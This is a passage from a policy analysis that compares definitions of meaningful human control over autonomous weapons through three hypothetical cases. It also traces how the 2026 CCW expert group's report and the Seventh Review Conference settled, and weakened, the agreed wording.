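Suppose testers report that a drone confuses buses with trucks in fog, and fog is forecast. The Deployer can reject the drone, wait for clear weather, or use it only on a stretch of road that troops have closed to civilians. If the drone can keep learning in the field, the Deployer may switch that off to make the drone more predictable. If the mission needs a limit that the engineers did not provide for, Kwik thinks the Deployer must choose another weapon.

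This helps a commander more in practice than a list of qualities such as predictability and reliability, because it shows which decision each piece of information is for. But Kwik does not specify how much information is enough, and leaves it to later work to establish how much transparency or intelligence IHL demands. Two Deployers could therefore follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions about the same road.

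Kwik also leaves open whether a weapon must have a live link to an operator. The sources agreed well enough on the other elements, but some insisted on a link and others denied that the law requires one. A drone released without a link might therefore pass all of Kwik's steps, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it in almost any situation.

Kwik's claim to have solved the accountability gap is too strong. Kwik argues that an informed Deployer cannot plead ignorance, and that choosing an unsuitable weapon or failing to restrict it is an act that causes the violation. This deals well with reckless commanders, but not with Crootof's case of a careful operator whose weapon causes an unforeseeable catastrophe. One peer reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* suggested that the paper might underestimate the "black box" aspect of AI, which would make such surprises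 more likely.

### Who writes the exceptions?

Graded rules can give engineers and commanders more specific guidance than a general duty to keep "meaningful" or "appropriate" control. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, for example, a drone for public roads needs a display on which an operator can choose the target. But a government could object that states must first agree on the rules, and they have argued about autonomous weapons since 2013 without agreeing on a treaty. The GGE's drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate" but mostly did not specify which level of control each context requires.

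Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that exceptions would make agreement easier. Some governments dislike a strict requirement because it threatens the Phalanx or Iron Dome, and they could negotiate exceptions for such weapons before accepting it. The strict requirement applies by default until states agree on an exception, so people keep more control if negotiations stall, whereas a rule requiring "appropriate" judgement would leave each government free to decide what is appropriate.

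This is an advantage only once states have accepted the default. Governments that want autonomous attack drones have a strong reason to refuse it. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise that major military powers have resisted a binding treaty and that willing states may have to negotiate elsewhere, as they did over anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not bind states that did not join it.

Governments could instead apply graded rules through their own weapon reviews. Amoroso and Tamburrini see the US directive as a partial example, since it treats defensive systems more leniently than other autonomous weapons. They object that national criteria differ and can change, so a weapon that fails a review today might pass under a later policy. The order to revise the directive in 2026 shows that policy can change quickly.

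Drafters must also choose how many conditions the rules should include. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, called the standard of meaningful human control useless without further refinement and proposed a test based on time, geography and discernment. A short test is easier to agree on but misses more differences between weapons. Even Amoroso and Tamburrini's long list leaves out the crew's skill, which they treat as a separate training requirement. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, include the competence of the available people among the factors that should change the form of control. This seems right given the Patriot shootdowns, though a treaty could hardly set a different level of control for each crew.

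### Will the exceptions spread?

Once some weapons have an exception, other governments will want one for theirs. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a state to notify the others of each exception it proposes, write it as a precise rule, and justify it ethically and legally. The need for agreement among states should limit the number of exceptions, but it may also encourage governments to describe their weapons so that they fit an existing exception.

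Small changes in the wording of the defensive exception affect which weapons qualify. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested level 4 for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. An automatic gun that shot at soldiers approaching a base could have qualified. Their later version covers only defence against objects, which excludes that gun but makes the Phalanx hard to classify, because it also defends ships against aircraft, which may have pilots. Amoroso and Tamburrini count the Phalanx as a defence against objects when crews use it against incoming shells and missiles. The exception therefore has to cover a particular use of the Phalanx, and other governments would find it hard to check which use a crew intends.

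### When conditions change during a mission

A weapon may also leave the conditions that justified its level of control. A ship might sail from open water into a busy strait with its gun still in automatic mode. The exception requires "sufficiently structured" surroundings, and someone on board would have to notice that the ship's surroundings no longer met that requirement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that their model nearly always keeps a person involved who could notice an important change. At level 3 the operator checks that nothing important has changed, and at level 4 the supervisor can abort the attack. Their suspicion of loitering weapons also helps their case, since those weapons are the most likely to still be operating after the information behind the attack is out of date.

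Losing the communications link is less dangerous at level 3 than at level 4. If jamming cuts the link, a level 3 weapon cannot attack because it needs a person's approval, but a level 4 weapon may continue because a person can only veto its attacks. It would then in effect be operating at level 5, with no human involvement. This matters little for a Phalanx, whose crew is on the same ship, but it is a good reason not to extend the defensive exception to weapons that operate far from their supervisors.

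Kwik relies more on preparation. Deployers should update their information until they decide to launch, and limit the weapon to an area and a period in which the situation is unlikely to change. They can also close the area to civilians. These measures make surprises rarer, but if a civilian bus still enters the area, only someone with a live link to the weapon can stop the strike.

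## Where does each definition place control, and do they judge the same weapon differently?

Article 36 (2016) relies mostly on a commander's informed judgement when the weapon is activated, whereas Sharkey wants a person to deliberate about every target. The table shows where each definition places control. "Required" means a weapon cannot meet the definition without control at that point. "Helpful" means control there can make up for weaknesses elsewhere, and "not needed" means the definition does not require it.

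| Definition | Design | Activation | Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Required | Required | Helpful |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| ICRC | Required | Required | Required if feasible |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Required | Required | Usually required |
| Bode and Watts | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Required | Helpful | Helpful |
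| Horowitz and Scharre | Required | Required | Not needed |
| Military lawyers' test of compliance | Helpful | Required | Not needed |
| US directive | Required | Required | Not needed |
| Sharkey | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Required | Helpful | Required |
| Kwik | Helpful | Required | Helpful |

The Campaign's row has no "required" entries because the Campaign has not said which of its components a treaty should make compulsory. Neither UNIDIR nor Ekelhof gives a test that a weapon could pass or fail. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* treats the phrase as a way to frame the debate, and Ekelhof described where armed forces exercise control without setting a minimum.

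Hardly anyone thinks good design alone is enough for meaningful human control. Boulanin and colleagues cite the ICRC's view that it cannot be, because real battlefields are too variable and unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are the exception in principle, because their definition allows the person who understands the weapon and is responsible for it to be one of its designers.

"Required" can also mean different things. At engagement, Sharkey wants a person to deliberate about the target, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would sometimes accept a person who can stop the weapon. The three invented cases below illustrate these differences in practice.

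### Case A: a ship's gun against missiles

A warship in the open sea expects a missile attack, and its captain puts a gun like the Phalanx in automatic mode for ten minutes, during which nobody approves individual shots. Tests have shown that the gun fires at missiles and not at other traffic. The crew knows the gun's faults, the radar shows no civilian ships or aircraft nearby, and a sailor can switch the gun off.

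| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Met | The crew knows what triggers the gun and limits where and for how long it operates |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Met | The gun has tight limits, fires at munitions and allows an override |
| ICRC | Met | Missiles are military objectives by nature, and no civilians are nearby |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Met | Narrow targets and controlled surroundings make up for weak supervision |
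| Bode and Watts | Not met | The crew cannot scrutinise each choice of target |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Met | The gun responds to the right things, and the captain understands it and answers for it |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Met | The captain makes an informed decision to switch the gun on |
| Military lawyers' test | Met | The captain can comply with IHL when switching the gun on |
| US directive | Met | A supervised gun that defends a ship against objects does not even need senior review |
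| Sharkey | Not met | The gun fires unless somebody stops it |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Undecided | Supervision is enough for defence against objects, but only if states agree |
| Kwik | Met | The captain can predict what the gun will do |

Nine of the twelve definitions accept the gun, but for different reasons. The ICRC pointed out in 2016 that IHL treats offensive and defensive attacks alike, so it makes no legal difference that the gun is defending the ship. The distinction between offence and defence matters a great deal under the US directive and to Amoroso and Tamburrini. If the crew instead used the gun to clear enemy drones from an empty stretch of sea, the ICRC would ask the same questions as before, but a new American weapon for this task would normally need senior review, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defence would no longer apply.

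All these verdicts assume the area stays empty. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so a clear sky around the ship may not stay clear for that long. The crew has to watch well beyond the gun's range, warn aircraft away, or be ready to switch the gun off. Boulanin and colleagues think a weapon used only against objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, but only if the user can be sure it puts no protected person or object at risk.

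Amoroso and Tamburrini want to allow guns like this one, but their default rule would forbid automatic mode until states agree on the exception.

The Geneva Academy, a research centre for humanitarian law and human rights, published a stricter reading of the law, under which people must exercise "active and constant" control over every individual attack, meaning continuous or at least frequent, periodic control. If the ten minutes count as one attack, the gun's crew probably has constant control over it as long as they watch throughout. If each missile is a separate attack, as the ICRC's 2025 position implies, the crew probably does not, because each attack is over in seconds.

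### Case B: a drone that searches for armoured vehicles

A loitering munition searches 50 square kilometres of countryside for three hours and strikes the first armoured vehicle it recognises. The commander knew about all the civilian traffic on the area's roads at launch, but nobody watches the munition afterwards.

The Hornet could not do this. It can fly for less than an hour and a half, even with the highest estimate of its range and the lowest of its cruising speed. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for long enough, but it looks for radars. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues reported that most loitering munitions were meant to operate under human supervision. We can no longer safely assume this, because an autonomous Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine in July 2026.

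The commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date during the search. Suppose that six civilian vehicles an hour, which nobody has assessed, enter each 10 square kilometres. For an area of *A* square kilometres and a search of *t* hours, the expected number of such vehicles is:

N = 6 × (A ÷ 10) × t

If the drone searched 10 square kilometres for one hour, 6 unassessed vehicles would enter the search area. If it searches 50 square kilometres for three hours, 90 enter, because the area is five times as large and the search lasts three times as long.

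The calculation assumes that traffic is steady and evenly spread, that nobody updates the commander's information, and that every vehicle comes from outside the whole area. This last assumption probably exaggerates the effect of area, because vehicles also drive from one part of an area to another. If traffic grew with the length of the boundary instead, the larger area would receive only about 2.2 times as many vehicles an hour, and the total would be about 40. If each of the 90 vehicles stays for ten minutes, only about five are in the area at any moment.

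The drone might misidentify one of these civilian vehicles as a target. If it scans all of them and has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misidentifying each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.6% in the small search and 8.6% in the large one. Even if the drone identified armour perfectly, it could kill people in a civilian car beside the armoured vehicle it strikes, and the commander could not have weighed that harm in advance.

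Article 36 treats the change from 6 vehicles to 90 as a loss of control in itself, because the commander can predict less. So do Boulanin and colleagues and the ICRC, who want users to be able to foresee a weapon's effects. For Kwik, the commander's awareness and predictions would be worse, and Amoroso and Tamburrini count loitering as a reason for tighter control. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, no control is lost if the drone would have responded correctly to all 90 vehicles. Horowitz and Scharre would ask whether the commander still had enough information to ensure the attack was lawful. Military lawyers and the US directive treat the traffic as a risk the commander must consider. Sharkey, like Bode and Watts, would object even if only 6 vehicles entered, because nobody examines the target.

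| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Undecided | Users must limit area and time "sufficiently", but there is no threshold |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Undecided | Nobody can intervene, but the Campaign has not made intervention compulsory |
| ICRC | Not met | There are civilians in the area |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Not met | Nobody supervises the drone in surroundings that change |
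| Bode and Watts | Not met | No operator understands the situation or can scrutinise the target |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Undecided | Tests would have to show how the drone responds to civilian traffic |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Undecided | The commander needs "sufficient information" to ensure that the attack is lawful |
| Military lawyers' test | Undecided | It depends on which precautions were feasible |
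| US directive | Undecided | Senior officials decide whether the design allows "appropriate" judgement |
| Sharkey | Not met | The drone selects and attacks with no human involvement |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not met | An operator must find the target or choose it from several |
| Kwik | Undecided | Kwik does not say how much information is enough or whether a live link is necessary |

None of the definitions clearly accepts the drone. Some give no clear verdict, mostly because they use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", which leave whoever applies the definition to decide how much is enough. Two governments could therefore adopt Horowitz and Scharre's definition and reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

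Whether Article 36 would accept an attack depends partly on what the commander knows about the enemy. If the commander knows that a tank company is somewhere in the area, a single judgement might reasonably cover its vehicles. If the commander only hopes that some armour will turn up, nobody has assessed a specific military objective, and Article 36 would probably reject the attack. The answer also depends on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins at activation, but they mention a rival interpretation that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Under that interpretation, Article 36's demand for a human judgement about each attack rules out an unwatched drone.

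Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rejected such weapons in 2018 because of the technology of the time, but a better drone might meet their two conditions.

The ICRC's view would change if the drone searched an empty desert, since armoured vehicles are military objectives by nature. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want an operator to approve each target, because the vehicles have crews. For the ICRC, limits on the target and the surroundings can sometimes replace a person watching, but Amoroso and Tamburrini almost never accept that.

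Supervision by video would partly meet Boulanin and colleagues' demand. But the ICRC would still object to the presence of civilians, and Sharkey would still want the operator to choose the target, as would Amoroso and Tamburrini. A supervisor would also see only part of the area at a time. A camera that picks out targets at 300 to 500 metres, as the Hornet's does, covers a strip 600 metres to a kilometre wide. At 100 kilometres an hour, and ignoring turns, the drone would take 30 to 50 minutes to scan the 50 square kilometres once.

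A commander might also be held responsible for a weapon that nobody controlled. The ICRC noted in 2016 that commanders who knowingly use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot predict may be criminally responsible for serious violations if the decision to use it was reckless. In such a case, the commander is blamed because the weapon was not under control.

### Case C: twenty seconds to approve each target

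A computer proposes targets, and a weapon strikes only if an operator approves. The operator sees each target's location, a picture and a label, and has 20 seconds to approve or refuse. The screen does not show why the computer chose the target, and nobody else has examined the target.

Under the definition that the ICRC and the US directive broadly share, this is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person makes every final decision. Most of the rules that governments and campaigners have proposed for autonomous weapons would therefore not apply to it, even though the operator may have no meaningful control over what the weapon does.

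| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Not met | The operator presses a button without "cognitive clarity or awareness" |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Undecided | The operator lacks time to deliberate, but the Campaign has not made this compulsory |
| ICRC | Not met | The operator cannot anticipate and limit the effects of the attack |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Not met | The operator can only rubber-stamp the computer's choice |
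| Bode and Watts | Not met | The operator does not know how the system selects targets |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Undecided | Other people and the computer may supply the control that the operator lacks |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Not met | The decision is not an informed one |
| Military lawyers' test | Undecided | It depends on whether the force could feasibly have checked the target better |
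| US directive | Undecided | An operator selects each target, but nobody has defined "appropriate" judgement |
| Sharkey | Not met | The computer picks one target and the operator only approves it |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not met | Approval is enough only in agreed exceptions, such as targets that people chose during planning |
| Kwik | Undecided | It depends on what the person who decided to use the system knew |

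Seven definitions reject these approvals, while only five reject the drone that nobody watches. Horowitz and Scharre's is among the seven, even though they think the robot arms control committee, which Sharkey chairs, asks far too much of soldiers in general. They accept that a pilot may fire a missile on the basis of sensor data alone, but they expect the pilot to combine those data with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation. The operator in this case has hardly any information to combine.

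Article 36's earliest list of requirements, which Horowitz and Scharre reproduce, included information on why any specific object had been suggested as a target. The operator does not meet that requirement either. In 2017 Article 36 described control as the means by which human judgement reaches a machine, and an operator who presses the button without having formed a judgement has none to pass on. The Geneva Academy briefing likewise says that people must stay involved in a way that lets them explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in the particular circumstances.

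Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may lack the information or options to influence what happens, or may be psychologically unable to respond well under the circumstances. But they assess the whole system, so their verdict depends on more than the operator. If the computer reliably distinguishes lawful from unlawful targets, and a commander understands its limits and answers for its use, the attacks may be under meaningful human control even though the operator contributes almost nothing. Sharkey would reject the arrangement no matter how reliable the computer was.

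They also discuss a philosophical example in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot all of them if he refuses. On one analysis, responsibility traces back to the captain, because he created the dilemma. Similarly, the officer who imposed the 20-second limit may be more to blame for an unlawful strike than the operator who approved it.

The operator may also feel less responsible. Boulanin and colleagues describe a "moral buffer", in which users of an automated system shift responsibility for the consequences to the machine. This differs from automation bias, because operators could correctly doubt a recommendation and still feel the decision was not really theirs.

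Twenty seconds can be enough. The West Point cadets had even less time and often resisted bad advice, but they could check it against a picture. If intelligence staff and lawyers have studied a bunker for days, a commander has approved the attack, and the operator only has to check that no vehicle has stopped beside it, 20 seconds may be plenty. Article 36 would probably accept this version, as would Horowitz and Scharre, because people have made an informed judgement about that target and the operator knows what to look for. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose an exception for targets that people select during planning, and they would accept this version too if states had agreed on that exception. Sharkey still would not accept it if a computer had proposed the bunker and the operator could only approve or refuse it.

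The operator's information must also be current. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the weapon responds a minute after the operator approves, a bus may have reached the bunker.

The US directive would normally require senior review for the unwatched drone, but it would not for this arrangement if the weapon had no autonomous mode. Yet the drone's commander may have spent a day studying the area, while the operator knows little beyond what is on the screen.

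An armed force may not need the time limit. In Shereshevsky's example, an AI system produces fifty targets a day. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each would finish in less than 17 minutes, but could spend more than nine minutes on each over an eight-hour shift.

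## What wording have governments agreed on?

Scholars and campaigners can use their own definitions of meaningful human control, but the governments in the GGE had to accept a single text. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a sentence. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The parties wanted to know what an agreement might contain before deciding whether it would be legally binding.

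The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. Its drafts had long called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the adopted report calls for "control and human judgement". Delegates argued hard over this change, which many thought affected whether people must be able to control the weapon or only have to judge that using it would be lawful.

### The drafts before the final session

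The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it for over two years. He based it on states' proposals, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

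At that session, Pakistan proposed a distinction between "judgement" and "control", according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21. Judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control meant the ability to act on those decisions by starting or stopping an attack, or by changing its method or target. A commander who decides that a drone should avoid a road full of buses has made a judgement, but has control only if they can keep the drone off the road.

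By December 2025 the group had provisional consensus on a full draft, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
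- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

Most of this list resembles what Article 36 and the ICRC had asked for. It does not include Sharkey's requirement that someone choose or approve each target. A separate paragraph prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, which is close to the ICRC's idea of control over effects.

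The June 2026 draft also required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons work. Campaigners had complained about the absence of this requirement from the December draft. The chair then turned the draft into a report for the group's last session, which began on 31 August.

### Why "human" moved

During that session, in den Bosch displayed new paragraphs that called for "control and human judgement" and moved context into a paragraph of its own. Under this text, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that using the weapon would comply with the law. The United Nations transcript of the discussion was produced by speech recognition and is not an official record, but the delegations' main positions are clear enough.

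Israel supported the new order. It thought some people would read "human judgement and control" as a single concept meaning that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it, without supervising it continuously afterwards.

The United Kingdom also favoured the change, for a slightly different reason. It argued that armed forces need many kinds of control to comply with IHL, only some of which are exercised by humans. People must make the judgements the law requires, and measures applied to the weapon, its surroundings and its use then put those judgements into effect. The British delegate warned that focusing on one point in a weapon's life could leave out important forms of control.

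Pakistan objected that "control and human judgement" could suggest a machine controlling itself. It said that people set the area, duration and target profile, so the text should call this human control. Norway shared the concern and feared that delegating more tasks to machines would reduce the human role in the use of force. It was willing to consider the new word order if the rest of the text made clear what people had to do.

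The two sides might have agreed about many actual weapons. If a commander sets a boundary and a drone's software turns the drone back at that boundary, Britain would count the software as a measure of control, and Pakistan would say the commander exercised human control by setting the boundary. They would be more likely to disagree if the software could move the boundary by itself. Israel did not want to require a person's approval for every such change, because software could lawfully update a system within limits that people had already set.

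### What must people be able to do after launch?

Much of the argument was about the word "provided". Norway thought the chair's sentence suggested that determining before activation that an attack was lawful would always be enough. Norway cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Israel objected to the same sentence because it could require a human determination for each use, which Israel believes IHL does not require.

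Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore opposed this because it seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It added that in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving nobody time to intervene meaningfully.

Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. This answers most of Singapore's concern about air defence. The captain in Case A can apply a judgement to the ship's gun by setting its limits, and later by switching it off. The proposal would be much harder to meet with a drone that searches for hours without a communications link.

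Canada preferred the original order but could accept the new one if the text still had people determine how much control was necessary. It understood judgement as working out which actions would make an attack's anticipated effects lawful. Those actions could be direct or indirect control, before or during the attack. On this understanding, a commander could control a drone indirectly by restricting its search area before launch, if that was enough in the circumstances.

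Panama argued that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates IHL. It was willing to accept the chair's paragraph with Ireland's additions, but wanted compulsory language to introduce the measures. Bangladesh worried that the word "indirectly" might allow a human role that was remote or merely procedural, and Nigeria raised a similar concern about nominal involvement.

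Pakistan explained the remaining difference most clearly. It noted that the United States had also proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. But if this required only care and diligence, a careful commander would satisfy it whatever the weapon could do. Pakistan also wanted people to have the capacity to act. For example, a commander might study a road thoroughly and then launch a drone that nobody can recall. If a convoy of refugees arrives unexpectedly, the commander has been careful but cannot protect it.

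### Which measures survived?

The adopted report keeps "control and human judgement", which In den Bosch later described as a requirement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the accompanying measures. States should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, suitably limit an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and be able to stop or neutralise the weapons as far as feasible.

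Governments had removed several other provisions, most of them in the last week. The table follows the main ones through the drafts.

| Provision | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | Adopted report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and scale | Included | Included | Included |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Dropped | Absent |
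| Deactivation | Timely, or replaced by a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Included | As far as feasible |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Included | Included | Dropped or weakened |
| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Included | Dropped |
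| Legal review of significant modifications | Included | Included | Dropped |
| No manufacture or acquisition of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Included, with narrow exceptions | Included | Dropped |

한겨레21 found that the provision on mission parameters was missing from the published report, but on the day of adoption Türkiye still referred to a paragraph about human-authorised mission parameters. Governments may have deleted the provision that evening or kept a weaker version.

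Limiting an operation's scale can include limiting the number of strikes, so losing the explicit limit on engagements matters less. Norway accepted this but wanted to keep the explicit wording as practical guidance. Requiring someone to authorise a weapon again after, say, three strikes would help keep its actions in line with the commander's intentions.

The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects was more important. Israel argued that IHL requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not require them to be able to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States thought the ban repeated the general rule that states must use these weapons lawfully. Austria replied that the paragraph fully reflected existing law and nobody had objected to it for a long time.

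If the American explanation is right and the ban was repetitive, removing it changed little. But the deletion was more than an attempt to avoid repetition, because Israel thought the ban went beyond the law and so disputed part of the ICRC's case for control over effects.

Delegates also disagreed about explaining how a weapon works. Russia, India and Israel said terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative offered definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Türkiye said absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Italy argued that understanding how a system reaches its results helps the people responsible for it to find biases and prevent unintended engagements.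 The final report still asks states to guard against bias in data and AI models and against automation bias, but leaves out all four requirements in the June draft.

### Duties or options?

Even the December draft introduced its measures with "should". In September, Israel wanted the text to say that control and judgement "can include, where appropriate" these measures. Canada did not regard them as obligations that already exist or that all apply together. Bangladesh wanted clear duties, and Pakistan did not want states to choose which measures to follow.

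The chair tried to avoid the problem with an introduction to the measures. Norway approved, saying it made them neither mandatory nor optional. The ICRC, which considered all the measures a minimum, pointed out that some already contained the word "can". Under that wording, a user would have to be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, but would not have to do so in every attack.

The final wording does not seem to make the measures duties. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye listed paragraphs that used "must", and the paragraph with the measures was not among them, although Türkiye said its list was incomplete. Whether the measures are duties has no immediate legal effect because the report is not a treaty, but it will matter if governments copy the paragraph into one.

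According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also stated its understanding of the text, joining the consensus on the basis that "control and human judgement" sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It understood each "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the report would not extend that treaty's duties to it. Other states do not have to share this understanding, but the statement shows that a government could join the consensus while believing it was accepting very little.

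### What the campaigners wanted to keep

Campaigners had cared more about the measures than the order of the words. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to retain the chain of command, the operational limits, the human role in changing a weapon's mission and the ability to deactivate it. It called these measures "human control and judgment", which applies "human" to both nouns in an order neither side had proposed. This fits its view that the content matters more than the term, since a treaty could use the campaigners' preferred phrase and still require very little.

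Human Rights Watch asked for the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and warned that anything weaker would undo governments' progress. Governments adopted a weaker text, which Human Rights Watch still accepted as a basis for negotiations. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who attended the session, told 한겨레21 that without the language on traceability, it would be harder to find out what caused an accident.

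Austria made a similar complaint to the committee preparing the Review Conference, saying that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations. Russia welcomed the report. It described human control as important for complying with IHL but wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state.

### The Seventh Review Conference

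The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorsed the report's elements and told the GGE to develop an instrument, again "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify how IHL applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The decision does not use the word "negotiate", as 日本時事新聞 pointed out.

The group must also consider whether states need to codify and develop IHL, and recommend what legal form the instrument should take. It could recommend a binding protocol. The decision was a compromise between very different proposals:

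| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of the parties | 15 a year |
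| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of the parties | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also thought nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits. The seven states that wanted a protocol by 2027 replied that governments should deal with the remaining questions during negotiations instead of repeating the discussion.

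The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one because the GGE must now write an instrument, not only its elements. But the mandate does not commit any government to a treaty. The law professor Andreas Ziegler titled his piece *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), and the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The GGE will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

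Most states wanted more, and in October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The General Assembly can outvote a minority, but under the CCW's consensus rule those five votes would have been more than enough to prevent a decision.

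### Did governments agree on substance?

Governments have agreed on some points. The adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator intervening. Before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood an exception for targets that people have chosen. A particular formation of vehicles can count as such a target, much as under the US directive, but a general class of vehicles cannot if the weapon decides which ones to attack. The drone in Case B, which strikes the first armoured vehicle it recognises, is therefore an autonomous weapon under the report. The arrangement in Case C, where an operator approves each target, probably falls outside the report's description.

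Governments could also disagree about which equipment this description covers. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final one refers to components "operating together". The chair thought the meaning was the same. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argued in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording might cover sensors and software in a loose network, even if they only sometimes help a weapon find its targets.

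Governments also agreed that people remain responsible for using these weapons and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. They accepted that limits on target, time and area can help people keep control. Constant direct control was not the main point of dispute. Even Norway and Pakistan, which wanted stronger wording, supported a sentence stating that it was not necessary. This convergence leaves little support for a general rule that someone must watch or approve every strike.

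They did not settle how strict those limits must be, or whether a person must be able to act on a new judgement after launch. A government that used the drone in Case B could point out that a commander had approved the mission and limited it to armoured vehicles, 50 square kilometres and three hours. Israel might consider this enough control if the attack complied with IHL. Norway could ask how the commander would respond if traffic on the roads changed. Both governments could cite "control and human judgement", and the report sets no maximum area or time to show which was right.

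The deletions are better evidence of this disagreement than the vague wording, since diplomats sometimes choose general terms for things they agree about. Governments could not agree to keep either the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects or the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ban would have given critics of the drone a specific rule to use against it, and the limit on targets would have protected a civilian truck that an army had borrowed.

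Because of the consensus rule, the report shows what the most reluctant governments would accept, which may be much less than most governments want. The large majority in the General Assembly does not show a shared definition either, because those 163 states voted for negotiations, and some would probably disagree about the drone too.

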